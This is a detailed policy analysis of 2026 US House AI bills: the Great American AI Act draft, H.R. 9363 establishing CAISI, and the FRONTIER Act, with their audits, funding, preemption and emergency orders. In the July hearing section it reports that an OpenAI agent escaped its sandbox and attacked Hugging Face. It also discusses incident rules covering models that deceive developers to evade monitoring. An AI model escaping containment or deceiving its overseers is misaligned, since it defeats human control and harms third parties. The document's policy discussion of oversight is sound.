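Some groups worried about advanced AI liked parts of the draft but objected to its preemption of state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the audits and the attention to loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the ban on state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had begun running advertisements against preemption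 in Trahan's home state that week.

In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the heads of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union rejected the whole proposal with a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. On 18 June more than 130 unions, consumer groups and other organizations, including Steinhauser's, sent a letter to congressional leaders. That letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), made the fullest case against the proposal.

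The letter argues that development and deployment can't be separated. If a state bans chatbots from helping people build bioweapons, companies have to train their models to refuse. Almost any rule about a model's behavior would affect its development, so a company could claim that federal law had displaced the rule. The letter points to California's AB 1064, a bill on chatbots and children. The bill dealt with deploying and operating chatbots, but critics complained that it would force companies to change how they trained their models.

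This reading of the text goes too far. Section 121 preserves laws on offering and using AI products, and makes no exception for products that a company would have to retrain to comply. It also displaces only laws that "specifically" regulate development. A state that banned the sale of a dangerous chatbot would have a strong defense.

The letter's other argument is harder to answer. Companies could raise preemption in lawsuit after lawsuit, and a state attorney general with a small budget might decide against years of litigation, even with a good chance of winning. The three-year limit makes this worse in one respect, since a company would only have to keep the question unresolved until the ban expired. The sponsors could reduce the danger by stating that a rule on deployment stays valid even if a company has to change its training to obey it.

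The sponsors had defended preemption when they released the draft. In their Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". Representative Houchin said in the release from Obernolte's office that a patchwork of 50 different laws would put America behind China, and that states could still protect children.

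The opponents' letter disputes that there is a patchwork, saying that states have passed very few laws regulating AI and have deliberately kept them consistent. It also notes that Congress dropped a similar ban from its annual defense bill in December 2025, months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium.

The point about zip codes is a good reason for federal safety rules, but not for stopping states from adding to them. Congress could set a national minimum and let California go further, which is what the letter asks for. The argument for stopping states has to rest on the cost of complying with different rules. That cost is real, but if states regulated only frontier models, most of the companies paying it would be among the richest in the world.

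Trahan's office also stressed that states would help enforce the federal rules. State attorneys general could receive confidential reports and sue for the same penalties as the US attorney general. The federal government could pause a state's suit by filing its own over the same violations, and the state's case would resume only if the federal one was dismissed without a binding ruling. An administration sympathetic to a company might therefore block a state's case by suing the company itself and settling for a small sum. Still, this is better than relying on federal enforcement alone, and opponents of the draft include it among the legitimate proposals in their letter.

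J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the government would have enough staff to enforce the rules. He also criticized the idea that Congress would regulate where states no longer could. In The Center Square's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*, he cited Congress's failure to pass meaningful laws on children's online safety and data privacy. The sponsors pointed to the expiry date, which Trahan's office described as "forcing Congress to remain engaged". But Congress could let the federal rules lapse along with the ban.

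### Democrats and Republicans

Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, three Democrats who led their party's House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, opposed the draft on the day of its release. In their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many of the groups they had consulted did not think it could even serve as a basis for discussion.

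Lieu's opposition was particularly awkward for Obernolte, who had led the House task force with him and cosponsored his bill to write the center into law. Lieu told reporters that the draft left out too many issues and that the commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year. Scott Peters, one of the three Democrats who backed the draft, had already conceded that it would not address every problem but called it an encouraging first step.

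Republican support was also thin. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter", even though the clause was meant to attract Republicans. According to the Center Square, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he had not reviewed the draft and would take up AI legislation once there was consensus on a package.

### Industry and the Cato Institute

Industry was divided. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets and private records at risk. To reduce that risk, the draft lets developers restrict how auditors handle sensitive material and exempts audit reports from public-records requests. Auditors would still see unredacted information, which is hard to avoid in a meaningful audit.

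The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, was friendlier. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado (2026) praised the combination of transparency, licensed auditors and a national standard. The center also wanted clearer accountability for auditors and a computing threshold that could change over time, according to ITIF's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

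The draft also differs from its sponsors' description on how the threshold can be changed. Trahan's office says the commerce secretary could update key definitions by regulation, but the text doesn't expressly let the secretary change the 10^26 threshold. Instead, it has the center's director recommend changes to Congress, starting by January 2028. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the rules wouldn't cover those models until Congress acted.

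In its overview of the draft, the Cato Institute favored clear and limited federal rules over improvised decisions like the administration's June restrictions on Anthropic's models. But it worried that the companies might gain too much influence over the licensing of their auditors. It also doubted that preemption would achieve much, because a company might follow California's rules on deployment everywhere instead of running a different product in each state.

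A separate Cato Institute analysis dealt with free speech. Section 141 of the draft orders only a study of "jawboning", meaning government pressure on companies to suppress or promote lawful expression. Cato wanted officials to disclose their contacts with companies of this kind, and noted that Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced a bill on jawboning within a week of the draft's release. It also warned that voluntary government standards, large penalties and strict auditors could together push developers to block lawful speech as a precaution. It suggested requiring the standards to be neutral about content, except for a short list of catastrophic harms.

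The audits seem a fairly small threat to ordinary speech, because they concern catastrophic risks and the weapons clause excludes publicly available information. A developer might still block legitimate questions about dangerous viruses, since its auditor would be more likely to criticize an answer than a refusal. Cato's argument about the June restrictions is stronger. Nothing in sections 111 to 121 would stop an administration from using export controls to take a model offline, even if the developer had passed every audit.

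### The White House and the next step

The White House appears to have taken no public position on the draft in June. In March, Kratsios had said the administration was "very optimistic" about getting a bipartisan AI bill done that year (Mueller, *White House doubles down on AI bill*, 2026). But Axios described the White House as skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. The executive order Trump signed two days before the draft came out expressly rejected mandatory licensing or approval of models before release, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

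The draft avoids both, since it licenses auditors and lets developers decide whether to release a model. But it requires frameworks, incident reports and audits, which was probably enough to worry an administration that preferred voluntary agreements. In their op-ed, Obernolte and Trahan called the order an important step but added that many people were asking whether the law could keep up.

By mid-June many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or on the House floor, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Obernolte told Politico that he would still pursue it, but would divide it into several bills because its subjects fell under different committees. The audit and transparency rules returned in July in the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a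 stand-alone bill drawn from the draft.

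## June and July 2026: the separate bill and the dispute over money

On 18 June 2026, the day more than 130 organizations sent Congress their letter against the June draft, Obernolte introduced the least disputed part of that draft as a separate bill. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, deals only with the center. It does not require audits, impose duties on AI companies or ban state laws.

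The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the record of the bill's introduction, lists four original cosponsors: Republicans Brian Babin, Tracey Mann and Scott Franklin, and Democrat Valerie Foushee. Foushee was one of the three Democrats who had opposed the June draft on the day of its release. Her support for the separate bill is good evidence that she objected to the rest of the package and not to the center.

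The bill also had an easier route, because it went only to the Science Committee, whose chairman had already signed on to it. The committee took it up on 25 June with nine other AI bills and approved it 29 to 0, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*. Lofgren (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, called the bill "critical legislation" and the center "a bipartisan initiative" in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*.

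The vote on H.R. 9363 was unanimous partly because members agreed to put off the hardest question, how much money the center should get. Roll Call reported that Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, complained that the majority had threatened to pull a different bill, on data centers, if she offered an amendment to it.

### What the committee's text would set up

At the markup, Obernolte replaced the whole bill with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The substitute would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the acronym CAISI but drops "Standards", and it never uses the word "safety". It still has wording from older versions. The heading of its main section, "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", comes from Obernolte's 2024 bill, and its last line would put the center's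 old name into the law's table of contents.

The commerce secretary would have 60 days to establish the center inside NIST and three months to appoint a director. The director would need suitable experience, a requirement the June draft lacked. But the secretary could dismiss the director at any time, as under the draft.

The director would have seven duties:

- Evaluate and improve the security of "covered" AI systems against seven kinds of attack, and reduce the risk that people misuse those systems.
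- Set up a process for developers to volunteer covered systems for testing, classified or unclassified.
- Evaluate covered systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and look for security flaws and malign foreign activity.
- Help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards.
- Find out whether companies are adopting those standards and what stops them.
- Follow AI development at home and in adversary countries, and compare the two.
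- Take any other action necessary for the center's purposes.

This list drops the draft's duties on fraud and job training, and the text now refers consistently to a "foreign adversary", which it defines. The director could still evaluate a French model, for example, because one clause covers any AI system the director considers relevant.

The testing agreements could matter most in practice. The bill would give the center a clear legal basis for both classified and unclassified evaluations. Any developer outside an adversary country could sign up, but none would be legally required to.

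The substitute lacks Obernolte's "regulatory toolbox," though. The June draft required the center to produce resources for other agencies' evaluations, but the substitute does not. Agencies could use any standards the center helped NIST write, and the catch-all duty might allow it to do more for them. Still, a center that kept closely to its listed duties would spend most of its time on national and economic security and might do little for agencies such as the FDA.

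### What counts as "covered"

The bill leaves it to the center to define which AI systems are covered. The center would have 180 days to publish the definition, working with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the head of the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The definition would have to identify the characteristics and capabilities of systems "with national or economic security implications".

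This is more flexible than the June draft's fixed computing threshold, because the center could update its definition without waiting for Congress. A broad definition would also put little burden on companies, because developers of covered systems would have no duties.

The bill protects confidential information shared by "covered entities," which it defines as entities that have shown they can develop or evaluate a covered system. Until the center publishes its definition of a covered system, no company qualifies as a covered entity, so a company that shared material in the first few months could not be sure the bill would protect that material. Congress could fix this with a temporary definition.

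In his order of 2 June, President Trump had already told agencies to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model" for the voluntary early-access system. The bill doesn't mention the order, so the government could end up with two official lists of important models. Many of the same agencies would draw up both, which makes a serious mismatch less likely.

### No power to regulate

The substitute states that it gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The House Science Committee stressed this after the vote in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, which presents the bill as preserving NIST's nonregulatory role.

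The bill keeps the draft's ban on using companies' information to regulate them. Because the bill does not mandate audits, that ban no longer conflicts with the center's other work.

Under the bill, the director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to. Publishing evaluations of American models could also require the developer's consent, because the center can't release what a company has shared with it. The center doesn't need consent to publish its tests of a Chinese model that anyone can download. If the bill became law, most of the center's published assessments of named models would probably still be of Chinese ones.

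The bill would also let the commerce secretary study whether to move the center to another agency in the department or make it a separate agency. The secretary can already order such a study without a new law, so the clause only adds a duty to send any finished study to Congress within 30 days. Moving the center would take another law, since the bill puts it in NIST.

The table compares the substitute with section 102 of the draft from the U.S. House of Representatives.

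| | June draft, section 102 | H.R. 9363, substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Left to the secretary of commerce | NIST |
| Duties | 27 | 7 (8 after an amendment) |
| Authorized money | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| Fees | From auditors and large frontier developers | None |
| Experts on special pay | No cap | 15 |
| Regulatory powers | Licenses and disciplines private auditors | None |
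| Seat in White House AI policy processes | Yes | Yes |
| End of the section | After three years | After five years |

The draft would authorize $300 million in total and the bill $120 million. Part of the difference makes sense, because the center would have less to do under the bill, which gives it no audits to supervise. But the smaller workload doesn't explain why the bill's yearly sum is only a fifth of the draft's, since both texts require the center to evaluate models, which is expensive.

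### The amendments

The committee adopted three amendments to the substitute by voice vote, all from Democrats. Bill Foster's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (House Science Committee, 2026) would have the center help NIST's laboratories with voluntary standards for testing AI agents, systems that take "self-directed actions" toward a user's goal. It applies to agents in general, including those outside the definition of a covered system.

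Foushee persuaded the House Science Committee to add testing that advances the "explainability and interpretability" of covered systems, or how well people can understand why a model produces a particular answer. Her change was small because the substitute already listed interpretability among the areas for standards.

The House Science Committee's record describes George Whitesides's amendment as telling the center to assess trends in autonomous AI research. The text he put to the committee instead adds autonomous AI research and development to the risks that the center can examine in its voluntary evaluations, and only where the center considers this "practicable and appropriate". It also gives the center an eighth duty, to follow how far AI systems can contribute to scientific breakthroughs. The center would therefore have to track AI's contribution to science, but it could decide not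 to test whether a model can do AI research by itself.

The members who offered the other four amendments withdrew them. Foushee's second proposal is listed in the committee's record as adding child safety assessments. Under it, the center would have looked for problems in systems that many minors use and helped NIST measure the risks to those minors. The text before the House Science Committee also added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the list of threats but defined neither term. Misalignment usually means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

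Foushee's two terms would have been a significant addition because they cover what a model might do of its own accord. The seven threats in the bill are mostly things that people do to a model, such as stealing it, tampering with it or tricking it into ignoring its rules. The list begins with "including", so the center could study the problems Foushee named anyway, but a director could also choose to avoid them.

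Obernolte offered two of the withdrawn amendments. In one, he asked the House Science Committee to strike the 15-person limit on experts receiving special pay. He acknowledged that he didn't yet know the right number.

The wording of the limit could be a bigger problem than the number. The secretary may appoint no more than 15 people "under this subsection", but the subsection covers ordinary staff as well as the specially paid experts. Read literally, the limit could hold the center to 15 appointments of any kind. Roll Call described it as a cap on "critical technical experts" alone, which is surely what the drafters meant, and the department could probably hire ordinary staff under NIST's general powers. Changing "subsection" to "paragraph" would remove the ambiguity.

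In his other amendment, Obernolte asked the House Science Committee to raise the $20 million in his own bill, which he called "insufficient", to $100 million. He withdrew this amendment as well, saying the right amount would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor.

In his opening statement to the House Science Committee, Babin had supported the increases and said that the funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". But he did not want the authorization to "undermine future progress on the bill". He didn't say who might object, but his caution suggests that a larger sum could lose votes on the floor. The committee's leaders from both parties wanted the center to have more money.

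### How much money the center needs

Congress gave the center $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop. For 2026, IFP counts $15 million, because it adds half of the $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. The figures in the 2026 debate were all higher:

| Source of the figure | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
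| IFP, limited version of the center | $26 million a year | No fixed period |
| White House budget request | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 |
| Lofgren's withdrawn amendment | $38 million, including $10 million to repay a loan | Fiscal 2027 only |
| IFP, fully equipped version | $84 million a year | No fixed period |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 |

The bill's figure is the lowest of the six and is below the White House's request. That request consists of an $11 million base and another $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assessments of AI progress. The White House made the request before Claude Mythos Preview and the interest in testing that followed.

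The bill is meant to strengthen the center, but it could make the president's funding request for the center slightly harder to meet. Congress can appropriate more than it has authorized, but House rules allow a member to object to the excess unless the House waives those rules.

Lofgren's amendment would have avoided this. She asked the House Science Committee to authorize $38 million for a single year and to set aside $10 million of it to repay an existing Commerce Department loan. The $10 million matches the loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. That would have left $28 million for the center's work, almost exactly the White House's figure, but with no authorization for later years. Repaying the loan all at once would use up an entire year's appropriation at the 2026 level.

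IFP is the only source of these figures to have published a detailed method. It estimated how many people the center would need for each task that the AI Action Plan and Lutnick had given it. IFP spoke to members of leading AI evaluation organizations and looked at staffing in similar bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

It then put a price on the staff. It assumed a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing somebody, which gives about $350,000 a person. The multiplier comes from the ratio of operating costs to salaries in NIST's own budget. For the fully equipped center, the technical and policy work came to:

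- $3.5 million for bringing AI experts into government
- $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field
- $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and other countries

These add up to $52 million, enough for about 150 people at IFP's rate. IFP added the cost of managers and support staff, then 10 percent for overhead. It then added 10 percent of the resulting sum for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing, bringing the total to $84 million.

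The limited version, at $26 million, would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. It would skip some of the plan's tasks, such as hackathons and joint work with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

IFP says its single salary figure is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. It also expects that the center could use its tests for many years without major updates, which would let it move staff to other work. That seems optimistic, since the best models were already close to full marks on some of the center's benchmarks in 2025, and a test that every good model passes is no use for comparing them. The computing allowance of less than $6 million a year also looks low for an office that has to run AI agents through long tasks repeatedly.

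IFP also argues that the center would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does. This comparison is a weak argument for a particular sum, because testing a model doesn't cost more when the government paying for it has a larger budget.

The estimate covers the Action Plan's tasks, some of which H.R. 9363 leaves out, but it is still useful for judging the bill because building and running tests are central to both the plan and the bill. In IFP's full version, those two items cost $38.3 million before computing and support staff. On $20 million a year, the center could do only part of that work.

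Obernolte's exact figure of $100 million is harder to justify. It is closer to IFP's full estimate than the bill's figure is, but he seems to have carried it over from the June draft, which gave the center much more to do.

The center could also get money from within the executive branch. IFP points out that NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70 percent is flexible, and that the center's work overlaps with what NIST's Information Technology Laboratory already does on AI. Commerce leaders could use a departmental fund for one-time expenses, and other agencies could pay the center to carry out evaluations for them. An administration that wanted a bigger center could therefore start building one without H.R. 9363, but it would have to take the money from other work at NIST, and the next administration could move it back.

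### The July hearing and the attack on Hugging Face

Obernolte raised the issue of funding again at a Science Committee hearing in July, when he asked Michael Kratsios whether the center had adequate resources. Kratsios replied that it could "certainly benefit from more". He said that people with the skills to test AI models can easily earn more in the private sector, and that the government should be able to recruit them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service.

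This was clearer support than Kratsios had given in January. His comments on recruitment also weaken the case for the bill's cap on experts, since the special hiring power is for short stints at higher pay. But in FedScoop's account he gave no figure and did not endorse the bill. Obernolte said the center would need "closer to $100 million a year" once "the dust settles".

The day before the hearing, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The model was working as an agent and had escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. At the hearing, Obernolte told Kratsios that the "loss of control at OpenAI" showed how urgent the center's mission was.

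The incident is a good argument for having government experts who can test AI agents, because a developer may misjudge how well its own sandbox works and outside testers might notice what it missed. Foster's amendment on agents, which the committee had adopted a month earlier, looked well chosen, as did the "model misalignment" language that Foushee had withdrawn.

The attack is a weaker argument for H.R. 9363 in particular, because the bill would not have required OpenAI to do anything differently. The company could have declined to let the center test the model and would have had no duty to tell the center about the attack. Under the June draft, the company would probably have had to report the loss of control.

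The committee had approved a softer version of that idea on the same day as H.R. 9363. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9333, would have NIST set up a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws and a national database to track them. Lofgren compared it to the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST already runs for ordinary software. The database could help other developers avoid OpenAI's mistake if companies chose to report their own mistakes.

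Within days of the disclosure, other members of Congress proposed much stronger powers in a new House bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The government would then need someone to judge which models were dangerous enough, and the center would be an obvious candidate. But companies might be less willing to volunteer their models for testing if the center helped shut models down.

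In November, Whitesides and two colleagues cited the attack when they launched an AI safety caucus, whose 26 founding members included seven Republicans.

### Six years of money in a five-year law

The section of H.R. 9363 on the center would expire five years after enactment, but it authorizes money for six fiscal years. The last, fiscal 2032, runs from 1 October 2031 to 30 September 2032.

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the section would expire on 31 December 2031, three months into fiscal 2032, ending the authorization for the other nine months. If Congress had finished the bill before October 2026, the section would have expired before fiscal 2032 began, and the last $20 million would have had no legal effect.

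The mismatch may be a mistake, or the drafters may have expected Congress to renew the section in time. Either way, it would do limited harm, because Congress can fund the center without a statute. The sponsors could also make the dates match by ending the section on 30 September 2032.

The five years in H.R. 9363 are a real improvement on the three in the June draft. Assuming the same signing date, the bill would protect the center for almost three years after the next president takes office in January 2029, compared with about eleven months under the draft. The protection would still end about a year before the inauguration of January 2033.

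## July to December 2026: the FRONTIER Act and the state of the legislation

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the June draft's rules for AI developers as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, joined them in introducing it. The bill is 74 pages long, compared with 269 for the draft, and does not mention CAISI.

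OpenAI had disclosed its model's attack on Hugging Face that same week. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Houchin called the attack the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Subramanyam said the bill was "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass before the end of the Congress.

### Three tiers of developer

The June draft sorted developers of frontier models by revenue alone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also counts what they spend on developing AI, and it measures both figures over the previous three years. The computing threshold for a frontier model is still 10^26 operations.

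| | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | Any | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a risk framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | Yes | Yes |
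| Register and pay a fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment by a licensed auditor | No | No | Yes |

Under the draft, a startup with little revenue could have trained a frontier model without filing anything. The bill requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish reports and disclose incidents. But a company moves up a tier only if it meets both tests, so a lab that spent $5 billion on training and sold almost nothing would need neither a risk framework nor an audit.

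The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That is odd, because the officials setting them would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers get the same abilities from less computing power. If a dangerous model needed only 10^25 operations in 2029, the law would not cover its developer until Congress amended it.

### What developers would have to do

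A developer would have 72 hours, down from 15 days in the draft, to report a safety incident once it has good reason to believe that one has happened. The definition of an incident no longer includes every failed safeguard, so companies would not have to wonder whether each successful jailbreak counts. It now includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified as a "loss of control", although the bill doesn't define that phrase.

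The sponsors did not fix one problem from June. A company could still argue that it has to report life-threatening incidents only to law enforcement, not to the Commerce Department.

Large developers would also have to send the department a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The public reports are due only when a model is released, and a company may use it internally for months before then.

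Two other changes make the rules stricter. The June draft would have let the commerce secretary choose whether to set minimum standards for the companies' risk frameworks. The bill requires the department to issue them within 180 days, which would make it harder for a company to comply by promising very little. The definition of catastrophic risk also now covers help with a "cyber weapon", so it could include an attack in which criminals direct a model step by step, which the draft's definition seemed to miss.

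The bill omits the draft's protection for whistleblowers. An engineer who reported that an employer was hiding an incident would have to rely on other laws.

### An under secretary instead of CAISI

Under the June plan, the center would have licensed the auditors and received the incident reports. The bill instead gives that work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation.

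The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write three sets of regulations, covering minimum standards for risk frameworks, the licensing of auditors, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require new disclosures. The under secretary would also review every incident report from a developer, keep a public register of large developers, settle disputes over redacted audit reports, and advise the secretary on emergencies.

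A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, lists these duties, and the bill's text supports the claim in the post's title. The bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions section. It provides no office, staff, or special hiring authority, and sets no deadline for the appointment. It authorizes no money, and the fees from large developers may cover only the cost of registering them. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center and let it pay experts more than the normal federal scale.

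The lack of staff could keep the licensed audits from ever starting. A very large developer must hire an auditor within a year after the under secretary first licenses one that has room for clients. This avoids a flaw in the June draft, under which companies might have had to hire auditors before the government had licensed any. But the bill sets no deadline for the first license, and if the under secretary never granted one, no company would have to hire a licensed auditor.

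CAISI would continue its voluntary testing. There is a good argument for keeping that testing separate from regulation, since a company may be more open with an office that can't punish it. The separation also fits H.R. 9363, which would deny the center's director any regulatory power. But the new under secretary's office would have to judge whether a company's precautions against a bioweapon are adequate, and most of the department's experts on testing models are at CAISI. The secretary could lend some of them to the under secretary. As long as no statute places the center in NIST, the secretary could also move the whole center under the new official, and companies would then be volunteering their models for testing by their regulator.

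The two bills could also conflict. H.R. 9363 bars governments from using what a company shares with the center to regulate that company. Suppose both bills had passed as written, and the center found that a model a developer had volunteered for testing could help a novice make a pathogen. The developer could argue that the secretary may not use the finding to restrict the model. The secretary might reply that test results are the center's own information, or order a new assessment from a licensed auditor, but either response would take time in an emergency. Congress could avoid this with an exception for imminent catastrophic risks.

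### Two kinds of audit, and immunity for one

The June draft had one auditor check both whether a company had kept its promises and whether the promises were good enough. The bill separates these jobs. Any competent outside firm could do the yearly compliance audit, which would check only whether a large developer had followed its own framework. Neither the firm nor the developer could own a stake in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result.

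A licensed auditor, or independent verification organization (IVO), would then judge whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate. It would report at least every six months, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each report. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, whereas the draft had allowed seven days to alert the attorney general.

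Under the draft, an IVO would have lost its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe. The bill would let the IVO keep its license if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer ignored the advice.

IVOs would keep the draft's broad immunity from lawsuits, with its one exception for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Victims who sued under that exception could not demand the IVO's documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. A company that lost $1 billion of property could recover nothing from an IVO, however careless the audit.

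The firms that do the yearly compliance audits get no such protection, although their job is easier and less likely to go disastrously wrong. Some may decide the work isn't worth the risk.

As in June, a developer could reject an auditor's recommendations without breaking the audit rules, as long as it honestly reported what it planned to do. But the government could now intervene.

### Emergency orders

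The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need their agreement. An order could apply to the whole model or only to some users or purposes. Unless it stated otherwise, it would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs.

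The secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip both if there was no time. Here is how the deadlines would work for an order served on 1 March 2028:

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
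| 10 April | The secretary's deadline to decide, if the request arrived on 11 March |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 9 July | A final order issued on 10 April lapses, unless the secretary renews it |

The secretary could renew a final order for 90 days at a time, with a new written finding for each renewal. A company that defied an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

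Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. In this example, the developer would have to wait 40 days to get into court. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, no court would consider whether the facts had justified it. The developer could ask for a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, but the secretary or an officer the secretary had chosen would also decide the case.

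The word "imminent" limits this power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or huge property damage. A present risk therefore qualifies even if the harm is far off. A secretary could argue that any model with a material chance of helping somebody make a weapon presents such a risk every day it is available. Congress could narrow the power by requiring the harm itself to be likely and near.

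The section would also restrain the government, because it would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the administration's June restrictions on Anthropic's models had been based on such a risk, this law would have required written reasons, a time limit and notice to Congress. An administration could still use export controls and give a different reason, such as keeping a technology away from a foreign rival. Anthropic would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

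### A narrower ban on state laws, with no end date

The June draft would have stopped states from specifically regulating the development of any AI model for three years. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing information about catastrophic risks
- outside audits of how developers handle those risks
- reporting safety incidents to a government

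States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people and companies use AI, their protections for children, and control over what their own agencies buy. California's law on public summaries of training data, which the draft's sponsors had expected to displace, would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the main targets. The bill's text is less clear. California could argue that the duties in SB 53 are not "new", since companies had them before Congress acted. The sponsors presumably mean any duty beyond the federal ones, and could remove the doubt by deleting "new".

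The ban also seems to let states prohibit outright the release of models above a certain level of danger, which companies might dislike more than the laws it blocks. The ban covers only disclosures, audits and incident reports, and such a prohibition would require none of these. The developer would point to a clause that preserves state rules on use only if they put no duties on model development or release. But that clause describes what states may keep doing and does not extend the ban beyond those three areas.

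The sponsors did not fix the gap between the start of the ban and the start of the main federal rules, and the licensed audits would begin even later than under the draft.

The biggest change is how long the ban would last. The draft's ban on state laws, its federal rules and its section on the center would all have ended after three years. The FRONTIER Act has no sunset clause, so its rules and its ban on state safety laws would last until Congress repealed them. By contrast, H.R. 9363 would give the center, which Obernolte first set out to protect, only five years.

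### Who supported the bill

The narrower ban won over some of the draft's critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, had opposed the draft because its preemption clause would have kept states from passing even light transparency rules. The group endorsed the new bill once the ban covered only the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

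In comments also published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent auditing of AI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Purser praised the audit provisions and the narrower preemption but wanted further improvements. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft and credited the sponsors with taking criticism seriously.

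Purser had good reason to welcome the narrower ban, but its duration seems to have received too little attention. The draft's ban would have expired after three years, whereas the bill's would last until Congress changed the law, even if the under secretary never put the federal rules into effect.

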